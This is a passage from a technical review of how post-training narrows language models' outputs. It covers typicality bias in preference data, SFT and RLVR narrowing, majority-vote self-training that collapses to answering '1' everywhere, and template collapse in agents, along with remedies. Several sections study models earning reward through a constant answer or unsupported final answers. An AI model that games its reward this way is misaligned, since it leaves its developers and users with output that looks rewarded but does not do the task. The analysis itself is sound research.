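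Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People might also often compare time to a river, as they have since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data would cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and a perfect training algorithm. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward will include a bonus for typical text. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's own probabilities to measure how typical a text is, and write the reward as

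r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

With the bias, training raises the reference odds between two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β, whereas without it those odds would stay the same. Suppose the reference model gives one joke 80% of the time and an equally good one 20%. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1 and the common joke's share rises to 94%. A smaller β makes the effect stronger.

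To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another base model. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

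This is good evidence that typicality predicts ratings, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organisation. If clear writing is also more probable under the base model, some of the measured bias is a preference for better answers.

The estimate also has to be converted before it can be used in the formula, because the test used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of equal length, this means dividing the estimate by the number of tokens. With β = 0.04, the exponent is then about 3.9 for five-token answers but only 1.14 for 100-token answers. In the joke example, that would raise the common answer's share from 80% to 99.5% for five-token answers but only to 83% for 100-token answers. With β = 0.001, the exponent would be 6.7 even for 100-token answers. By this calculation, typicality bias could easily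 collapse a model's choice of names, but it would need a very weak KL penalty to collapse longer texts to the same degree.

In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This test did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 rather than people had chosen the preferred answers.

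### What the prompting remedy shows

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke. They reason that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied set. The table shows variety in meaning as a percentage, averaged over several models.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
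|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method roughly doubled variety for poems and jokes, but more than half of the gain on every task came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from adding probabilities to the list. When asked simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers with an ordinary list of up to 100 items and 87.2% with probabilities added. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

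Narrowed models can still produce varied answers when prompted differently. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the variety of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 22.5% before fine-tuning to 5.3% after DPO when it was asked for one answer at a time. Asking for several answers with their probabilities raised this to about 15%. But the method also helped after SFT alone, before the model had learned from any preference comparisons, so its success doesn't identify what narrowed the model.

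Typicality bias also can't explain narrowing under RLVR, which involves no raters. In RLHF, the bias may be hard to remove, because more comparisons from people with the same taste would only measure that taste more precisely.

### Supervised fine-tuning narrows models too

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse comes largely from a 2022 forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Its main example was the strong preference of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for particular completions. The post said the model had been trained with RLHF, but it later emerged that it had not, which suggests that some other kind of fine-tuning caused these preferences.

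SFT can reduce the variety of a model's answers because it usually shows only one answer to each prompt. For a prompt x with reference answer y*, it minimises −log π(y* | x), which depends only on the probability of y*. If a problem has three valid solutions and the example contains the first, training makes the first more probable. Since probabilities add up to one, the other two tend to become less probable even though they are correct.

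Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, compared this kind of training with GRPO on MATH, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | Base model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 48.1% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Pass@100 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 56.0% | 68.0% | 75.2% |
| Entropy of final answers | 2.45 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

SFT and GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy on single answers, but SFT reduced entropy more and raised pass@100 less. The difference in entropy is hard to interpret, since entropy on these problems mostly reflects how varied the wrong answers are. The difference in pass@100 is more convincing, because it means the GRPO model could solve problems that the SFT model missed in a hundred attempts.

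The comparison may still be unfair to SFT. The accuracy of 62.4% matches the paper's figure for SFT after 5,000 steps, which suggests that the comparison used that checkpoint. The loss on held-out examples was lowest at step 1,000 and had more than doubled by the end of the run, so an earlier checkpoint might have kept more variety.

SFT doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match, and that SFT can bring a model's variety closer to that of the data whether it starts too high or too low. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where training on examples from two teachers removed much more variety than training on examples from many sources. The variety of the examples seems to matter more than the method.

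### Does RLVR reduce the number of problems a model can solve?

Researchers have long disputed whether RLVR raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models overtook RLVR-trained models when each had many attempts. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@100.

These results can both be right, because the outcome depends on the number of attempts. If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@100 is 63%, but its pass@1,000 is almost 100%. A trained model that can no longer solve that problem will still score higher at 100 attempts if it has improved enough on other problems, but it may fall behind at 1,000. A test can also be too easy to settle the question. On GSM8K, all the Olmo 3 models reached between 94% and 97% with 16 attempts, which left little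 room for them to differ.

The ranking of two models can change well before 100 attempts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the Olmo 3 reasoning model solved 87.7% on the first attempt and the chat model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the chat model solved 98.2% and the reasoning model solved 95.7%.

### When is narrowing an improvement?

Narrowing the range of its answers can make a model more accurate. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and that its confidence is well calibrated. It will be right 90% of the time if it always answers yes, but only 82% of the time if it answers yes with 90% probability and no with 10% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

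Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing in Olmo 3 was useful by measuring variety among all answers and then among correct answers only. If variety falls among all answers but not among correct ones, the model has mainly stopped making varied mistakes.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three test sets) | 57–64% |
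| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, more than 90% of the apparent loss of variety came from wrong programs disappearing. But text embeddings may miss differences between programs, and in a separate comparison of code structure, the reasoning model's correct programs were fairly uniform.

In maths, the models lost some variety among correct solutions, but users who want one answer gained far more than they lost. The reasoning model solved 93% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt, and a majority vote over 16 answers added only 0.4 points. Voting added 24 points to the base model's 56%, which still left it below the reasoning model's single-attempt score.

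Narrowing does harm when a model settles on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, majority voting was less accurate than a single answer for every Olmo 3 model. On such questions, seeing a model repeat its answer would give a user false confidence.

In creative writing, the finished Olmo 3 models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons but had lost 63% of their variety. The finished models therefore give each reader a better story, but one much like the stories many other readers get.

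The reasoning model lost even more variety, 78%, on PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values. It may be giving everyone a single view, but a model that set out the same three opposing views in every answer would also score as highly uniform. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

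## How can a model come to answer every question the same way?

A model can end up giving one answer to every question if its reward measures agreement among its own responses instead of correctness. Developers use these self-consistency rewards when they have questions but no answer key. The simplest, TTRL's majority vote, rewards every response that gives the most common final answer. Training on this reward often makes a model better at maths for a while, but if training goes on too long, the model may answer "1" to everything.

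In a related fault, an agent's reasoning turns into a template that would fit almost any situation, although the wording still varies between attempts. This can happen even when the reward comes from the task itself.

### Training on the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters. In each round the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems. A response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. The researchers trained on three collections of problems and repeated each run with rewards based on the true answers. They tested the models on recent competition problems that weren't in the training data.

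At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three collections. On MATH and past AIME problems, it did about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 harder problems, the two runs improved together at first, but the majority-vote run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run trained on true answers kept improving. Majority-vote training on MATH also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed on DAPO too, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

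As test accuracy fell, the reward jumped towards its maximum and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. After 1,200 steps the model gave the answer 1 to every problem. One problem asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5. The answer is eight, and the original model had begun to work it out, but the trained model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Another response was "drained", a boxed 1 and a fragment of computer code. The text around the answer was close to random, so its entropy was very high, and a developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed the collapse.

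### Why a constant answer earns the full reward

When a majority vote decides which answer is rewarded, the average reward on a question is roughly the probability of the model's most common answer. If 60% of responses give 12, about 60% earn the reward, whether or not 12 is correct. A model that always answers 1 earns the reward every time, whereas with an answer key it would earn it only on the few problems whose answer is 1.

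The runs included a KL penalty, but with β = 0.001 it was too weak to matter. Suppose the original model answers 1 to a question once in a thousand attempts. A model that always answers 1 then has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the original, so the penalty is only about 0.007, compared with a gain in reward of 0.4 in the example above.

The division in GRPO adds to the pressure. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as agreement grows, GRPO punishes each dissenting response more heavily. If a share m of the group gives the majority answer, those responses have an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and all the others have −√(m/(1 − m)). For a group of 32, this gives:

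| Responses with the majority answer | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 24 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |

The one dissenting response in the last row receives the largest penalty in the table even if it is correct. But dividing by the standard deviation isn't necessary for collapse, because Shafayat and colleagues' algorithm worked without it and their model still collapsed.

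Other rewards that a model generates for itself have the same weakness. Some score a response by the model's confidence, for example by how low the entropy is at each token. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards with majority voting. All of them strengthened whatever the model already preferred, and performance rose and then fell with each. The timing of the fall depended more on the model than on the training settings, which suggests that better tuning won't remove the problem.

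A model can also earn the full reward by always answering 12 to one question and always answering 7 to the next, even if both answers are wrong. Something similar happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all 32 responses to a problem agree, every advantage is zero and that problem no longer changes the model. The reward therefore explains why a model answers each question consistently, but not why it gives the same answer to every question.

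### When the answer no longer follows from the reasoning

A model can also earn its reward with a final answer that its reasoning doesn't support. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found this in models whose reward quickly approached its maximum during training (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026). These models had memorised answers to the training problems and improved little on new ones.

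The researchers compared Qwen and Llama models trained on weak rewards, including noisy labels and rewards without an answer key. The models that improved on new problems were those whose reasoning supported their final answers before reinforcement learning began. Varied responses alone did not predict improvement, since Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models but did worse on new problems. When the researchers first fine-tuned a Llama model on examples with written-out reasoning, it could learn from the weak rewards too.

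Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, attribute the collapse under majority voting to a shortcut in the update. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the update directly raises the probability of the tokens that spell out that answer, so the model can get more reward without reasoning any better. In their runs, the number of different final answers in a batch fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until all the answers in a batch were the same.

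Their method leaves the tokens inside the answer box out of the update, so the reward can change only the text around them. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with the share of responses that agree. The model then compares pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer each time, adding votes to make this share more reliable. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks. For methods that collapsed late in training, the scores come from the best version before the collapse.

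| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Ye and colleagues' method | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Training stayed stable for all three models, and the scores came close to those from training on the true answers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out the answer tokens, because the method also changes the reward. A constant answer still earns the most under the new reward, so the model could in principle learn to write reasoning that always leads to 1, although this is probably harder to learn than repeating the 1 itself.

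### Why majority votes often work

Majority votes are often wrong on hard problems. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the chance of the most common answer being correct falls almost linearly as it gets fewer votes. Surprisingly, training on these votes can still nearly match training on the true answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that errors from wrong labels mostly cancel when an update adds up the changes from all the problems in a batch, because those errors usually have little in common. The changes from correct labels tend to reinforce each other, since what helps on one problem tends to help on others. For example, 100 changes of one unit each in a shared direction add up to 100 units, while 100 errors of the same size in unrelated directions add up to only about √100, or 10 units.

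The researchers tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the same responses, they calculated one update from majority votes and another from the true answers. After they corrected for random variation between batches, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. On 82% of these, the update from the whole batch still made correct responses more likely, according to a first-order estimate.

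The pattern of the labeling errors mattered more than their number. When Wilson and colleagues reversed about a fifth of the true labels at random, the direction of the update didn't change. They then reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The cosine between the resulting update and the update from the true labels, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, dropped to 0.29. With 31% of the labels reversed by this rule, it was −0.13, so the update moved the model slightly away from the right direction.

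Majority-vote training and training on the true answers produced different results, even though their updates were nearly identical at each step. After 20 steps on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on the true answers had raised it to 84.5%. Errors from successive steps also had slightly more in common than expected by chance. These runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model began to fail after 400 to 600.

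This account also suggests that majority votes become dangerous when a model starts to give the same wrong answer to many problems. Its errors are then related, so a larger batch won't cancel them.

### How separate questions drift towards one answer

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces the drift to parameters that affect all questions at once. It uses a simplified model that answers yes or no. The model's preference on each question has two parts, one specific to that question and one shared by all questions. In a language model, the shared part could be a bias towards short answers or towards a particular number.

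Let p be the probability of "yes" on some question. If the model samples three answers and the majority earns the reward, a simple policy-gradient update changes the log odds of "yes" on average in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 50% and negative when it is below, so each question moves towards the answer it already favours. Imagine that half the questions lean towards yes and the other half lean equally towards no. Their effects on the shared part cancel. Now let a chance imbalance in the samples raise the log odds of "yes" by 0.2 on every question:

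| Probability of "yes" in the two halves | After the shift | Average push on the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 65% and 45% | +0.021, towards yes |
| 95% and 5% | 96% and 6% | −0.007, back towards no |

When the model is undecided, a shared shift toward yes strengthens the push toward yes from yes-leaning questions and weakens the push toward no from the others, so the shift grows. It shrinks when the model is confident. With three samples per question, the shift grows when the probability of answering yes is between about 21% and 79%. The part of the model's preference specific to each question gradually moves that question out of this unstable range, but by then the part shared by all questions may have moved far enough to give them all the same answer. This is more likely when there are more questions.

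Ding tested this with a small transformer that read six digits and judged whether the first three added up to more than the last three. The network trained briefly with correct labels, then with majority votes alone. In the runs that collapsed, it gave every input the same answer, so the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell to chance. Ding also built a version that reads the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts one result from the other. Anything that shifts all answers the same way cancels out, and this version never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared bias, the collapse returned, and it occurred in nearly every run once the bias was strong enough.

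This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in a small network, but Ding did not test a language model. The theory's predictions for individual cases, based on the network's state before training, were also right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

Another experiment added a bonus for keeping yes and no answers balanced over each batch. The network stopped giving a single answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the sums. Counting different answers can therefore fail to reveal that a model has stopped doing the task.

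### Stopping early, fixed labels and easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was early stopping. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled sample was enough to decide when to stop. Early stopping keeps the gains already made but prevents further ones.

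The second remedy was to label the questions once, by majority vote over the original model's answers, and keep those labels for the whole run. A constant answer no longer earned the full reward, because the labels didn't change with the model. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that fixed labels may weaken updates. At step 20 of one run, the original model's votes were correct on 33% of problems and the current model's on 35%. Yet an update based on the original model's votes moved the model only 63% as far in the direction of the true-answer update as the true answers would have, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. Shafayat and colleagues saw no large disadvantage from fixed labels over full runs with a different model, so the weaker updates may slow learning without changing the final result.

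The third remedy was to train on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers chose these problems either by how often the original model solved them or by how often its answers agreed with each other. The second method needs no answer key. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached about the same level as when training on the full set with the true answers. The paper calls this curriculum learning, although the model never moved on to the harder problems.

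*RESTRAIN*'s finding and Ding's theory help explain why easy problems are safer. Majority votes on them are more often correct, and a confident model dampens any shared drift. The average reward on these problems also quickly reached about 0.9, so giving a constant answer could raise it only a little. But Shafayat and colleagues warn that collapse could still occur with longer training.

### How large a bonus for rare answers must be

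Another approach is to reward responses for giving unusual answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large such a bonus has to be. If N of the G responses in a group give a certain answer, each of them receives an extra

c × log(G / N)

where c sets the strength of the bonus. Consider a model close to collapse, with G − 1 responses giving the leading answer and one giving another. The leading responses score 1 + c × log(G / (G − 1)), and the other response scores c × log G. The rare answer scores higher if

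c > 1 / log(G − 1)

The threshold is about 0.51 for groups of 8 and 0.24 for groups of 64. Below it, the model's outputs keep concentrating on the leading answer.

This calculation assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Some developers instead add it to the advantage, after the division. Near collapse, the division widens the gap between majority and minority responses from 1 to G / √(G − 1), which is about 3 for a group of 8, so a bonus added afterwards must be about three times as large to have the same effect. If the responses start out more varied, preventing collapse takes a bonus two to three times the original threshold.

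Hwang and Hwang tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. Training on majority votes mostly led the model to answer every question with the same letter. Every run collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 1.2 times the threshold.

They then trained a maths model of the same size on 128 MATH-500 problems, with groups of 8. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Here collapse meant that at least 95% of the model's answers to a given problem were the same, regardless of its answers to other problems.

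| After 200 steps | Share of problems that had collapsed |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 66–79% |
| Bonus of 0.6, added before the division | 0–2% |
| Bonus of 0.6, added after the division | 62–77% |

Preventing the collapse made single answers less accurate. With the bonus in the right place, pass@1 was only 36.5%, compared with 48.1% without a bonus and 35.4% before training. Pass@32 was higher with the bonus, at 71.0% compared with 56.1%, so the samples included a correct answer for more problems. The researchers also used a process reward model to select the best of 32 responses. The selected response was correct on 56.9% of problems with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but on 60.3% for the model before training. On these problems, the bonus kept much of the variety that the model already had but did little to improve the model.

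Hwang and Hwang also prove that if each question is considered separately, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability. It can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer the most common if a wrong one already is. The reward needs some information about correctness to do that.

### Agents and the echo trap

An agent trained on real task rewards isn't rewarded for matching its own other answers, and a constant answer fails if every puzzle needs different moves. Its reasoning can still become uniform, because the reward usually depends on what the agent does and not on what it writes beforehand.

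*RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents in simple games, described an early version of this failure as the "echo trap". In a game where the agent chose between two slot machines, its reasoning was varied at first but later repeated the same phrases. The agent had settled on wording that happened to accompany rewards. Rewards for different attempts at the same task became nearly equal, and entropy fell. Sudden, very large updates followed, after which performance usually didn't recover. The spread of rewards often shrank before the average reward fell, so it could serve as an early warning. The study's main remedy was to train only on the starting states where rewards varied most, and it also recommended using a diverse set of starting states.

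Falling entropy is easy to notice. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues studied template collapse, which is harder to notice because entropy stays high. An agent solving a puzzle might write "I should plan my route carefully before moving" on one attempt and "Let me think about the safest path" on the next. The wording varies, but neither sentence contains any information about the puzzle.

### Matching reasoning to its prompt

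Wang and colleagues' identity splits the total entropy of the reasoning into its dependence on the prompt and its variation within a prompt. The second part is the entropy that developers usually track. To estimate the first, the researchers test whether the model itself can match a piece of reasoning to the prompt that produced it:

1. They collect the reasoning that the agent wrote during training for each of P prompts.
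2. For each piece, they calculate how probable the model finds that exact text after each of the P prompts.
3. They count how often the text is most probable after its own prompt.

Reasoning that mentions a box to the left of its target should be most probable after the prompt with that layout. A general remark about planning is about equally probable after any prompt. With 64 prompts, chance alone would match reasoning that contains no information about its prompt to the correct one 1.56% of the time.

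A finer version takes the log probability of the text after its own prompt and subtracts the log of the text's average probability over all P prompts. The result is 0 if the text is equally probable after every prompt. With 64 prompts, the maximum is log 64, or about 4.2, which is reached if only its own prompt could have produced the text. For monitoring, the researchers divide the result by the length of the text and rescale it.

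The experiments covered seven tasks, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. Without any countermeasure, the agents' dependence on the prompt fell well before their success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the rescaled measure of this dependence had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, so the measure is better suited to warning of a problem than to predicting how well an agent will do.

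Two other signs were less useful. Agents kept following the required output format almost perfectly even when their reasoning had stopped depending on the prompt. Their reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where the researchers tracked its length. Templates tend to be short, but an agent that has learned its task may also need fewer words, so either could explain the shorter reasoning.

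### Why weak reward differences lead to templates

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by comparing two forces in each update. One comes from the task and depends on differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. They show that its strength is at most proportional to the standard deviation of those rewards. The other comes from the KL penalty and from an entropy bonus, which many developers add to keep outputs varied. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the force from the task grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the other force stayed about the same.

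If all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate the update. The entropy bonus favours varied wording whether or not it relates to the prompt, which fits the pattern of template collapse. The argument is weaker for the KL penalty, because it pulls the agent towards the reference model, whose reasoning presumably depends on the prompt. The size of a term's contribution to the update also doesn't show which direction it moves the agent.

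A more direct test trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every round, ranked by reward variance:

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Dependence on the prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

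The agent's responses depended less on the prompt with each reduction in variance, while entropy showed no such pattern. The drop in success is harder to attribute to templates, because the agent also learns less about the task from prompts on which every attempt gets a similar score.

### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* is to leave uninformative prompts out of the update. In each round, the algorithm ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, the total is 10, so the algorithm keeps the first three, which add up to 9. When most prompts are uninformative, it keeps only a few. A rule that always kept the top half would also keep the prompt with a variance of 0.6, even though it adds little.

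The table shows each 3-billion-parameter agent's best success rate during training. MetaMathQA consists of maths questions that the agent may try several times, and Countdown is the number puzzle described earlier.

| Task | PPO | PPO with filter | GRPO | GRPO with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| FrozenLake | 67.0% | 77.9% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
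| Countdown | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

Filtering helped most on Sokoban, where both agents had done badly without it. It also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% on that task, because fewer prompts entered the update. With Dr. GRPO it made little difference on any of the four tasks, and with GRPO it lowered the success rate on FrozenLake.

Wang and colleagues trace the FrozenLake result to prompts with similar reward variances. Filtering also did harm in a GRPO run on that task, where the standard deviation of the variances was only a third of their mean, so the filter could not clearly separate useful prompts from useless ones. In two Sokoban runs where filtering helped, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. A developer can calculate this ratio from a single batch before deciding whether to filter. Filtering also stops helping when rewards vary mainly through luck.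 When the researchers made the ice more slippery, the advantage of filtering disappeared once at least 80% of the movement was random.

A separate comparison on Sokoban complicates the explanation. When the researchers kept every prompt but used only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards, the success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the measured dependence on the prompt fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering whole prompts raised the success rate to 23.6% and the dependence to 1.80. An agent can do better while its reasoning depends less on the prompt, at least by this measure. Some of the benefit of filtering may also come from clearer differences in reward.

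## Do varied prompts, KL penalties and diversity bonuses prevent collapse?

Varied prompts, KL penalties and diversity bonuses can all reduce the loss of variety, but none of them reliably prevents collapse. Adding prompts helps some models learn, but there is little evidence that it keeps their answers to a given prompt varied. A KL penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy somewhat, and reversing the direction of the penalty has had mixed results. Diversity bonuses work best when they reward variety only among correct or good answers, because a bonus for variety among all answers also encourages varied mistakes.

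### The number of prompts and their variety

With a fixed budget of attempts, an algorithm can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off on a small agent that learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Every update used the same total number of attempts, so fewer attempts per starting state meant more starting states. They also tested the agent on two tasks it had not trained on, FrozenLake and a version of Sokoban with new symbols.

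| Attempts per starting state | Sokoban | Sokoban, new symbols | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| 16 | 20.3% | 21.5% | 19.5% |
| 8 | 20.3% | 19.5% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 25.4% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 22.3% | 12.5% |

More starting states made no difference on the puzzle the agent had trained on. On the new tasks, four attempts per state did best, but most of the differences are small. Each score comes from 256 test puzzles, so its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Only the drop to 12.5% on FrozenLake is clearly larger than that, and it fits the researchers' explanation that an agent learns by comparing several attempts at the same state. These scores measure success, so they don't show whether varied starting states keep an agent's reasoning from becoming repetitive.

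Rahman and colleagues trained models on 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 problems while keeping difficulty roughly constant. They drew the problems evenly from all difficulty levels after removing those that the model always or never solved. With eight maths problems, the reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model kept rising for about 300 updates, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points. Training it on 2,048 problems was hardly better. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model nearly reached its maximum reward on eight problems after 55 updates and gained only 10.8 points. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially on new ones.

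Qwen models also needed more problems when trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data. The useful number of prompts therefore seems to depend on how well a model's pre-training covered the subject.

On maths, science and graph puzzles alike, the model that improved most on new problems also had the widest range of responses whose reasoning supported the answer. Variety alone didn't predict which model would improve.

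Narrowing can also spread from one prompt to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared the number of different final answers that models gave during training with the number obtained by sampling the untrained model equally often. Training reduced this number, even on questions the model had not yet solved. A reward for correctness can't have favoured one answer over another on those questions, because every answer had been wrong. The narrowing probably came from updates on other questions, which change the parameters that all questions share.

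*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the entropy of responses fell throughout training. The paper's method gave less varied responses than the baseline on tasks where the reward relied on a known answer, and more varied responses on tasks where a model judged them without a known answer to compare against.

Varied examples for a model to imitate before reinforcement learning can also make its answers more varied afterward. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned some Qwen3 models on dissimilar example solutions and others on similar ones, then trained both groups with the same reinforcement learning. After 75 steps, correct answers from the models trained on dissimilar examples shared fewer word pairs with each other than those from the models trained on similar examples. This held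 at both model sizes, but the measure can't distinguish different solution methods from different wording.

More prompts also can't repair a reward that a constant answer satisfies, as under majority voting.

### How strong should the KL penalty be?

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a setting small enough to count every distinct answer. A one-layer transformer had to write a path between two points in a network of 100 points, and many pairs had several valid paths. The reward was 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. To measure variety, they sampled 100 answers for each pair and counted the distinct valid paths.

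Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its answers became less varied until it gave only one path per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs declined as variety fell. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but made more mistakes on the training pairs, and a stronger penalty increased both the variety and the mistakes.

Part of this result depends on the algorithm. The researchers didn't subtract an expected score from the reward, so training kept reinforcing whichever paths the model happened to sample, even when the model was always right. GRPO would have stopped reinforcing them at that point, because every answer in a group would have earned the same reward.

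The right strength for the KL penalty also depends on the starting model. According to their analysis, the penalised optimum multiplies the original probability of each next step by exp(p/β), where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid path and β is the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one step always leads to the target and the others never do. With β = 0.5, the factor for the good step is about 7.4, so the optimum takes that step 92% of the time if the original model took it 60% of the time, but only 28% of the time if the original model took it 5% of the time. This may explain why some studies find that a KL penalty helps and others find that it hurts.

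For agents, *RAGEN* reports higher success rates and longer stable training without the KL penalty. The penalty may also contribute to template reasoning when rewards barely differ.

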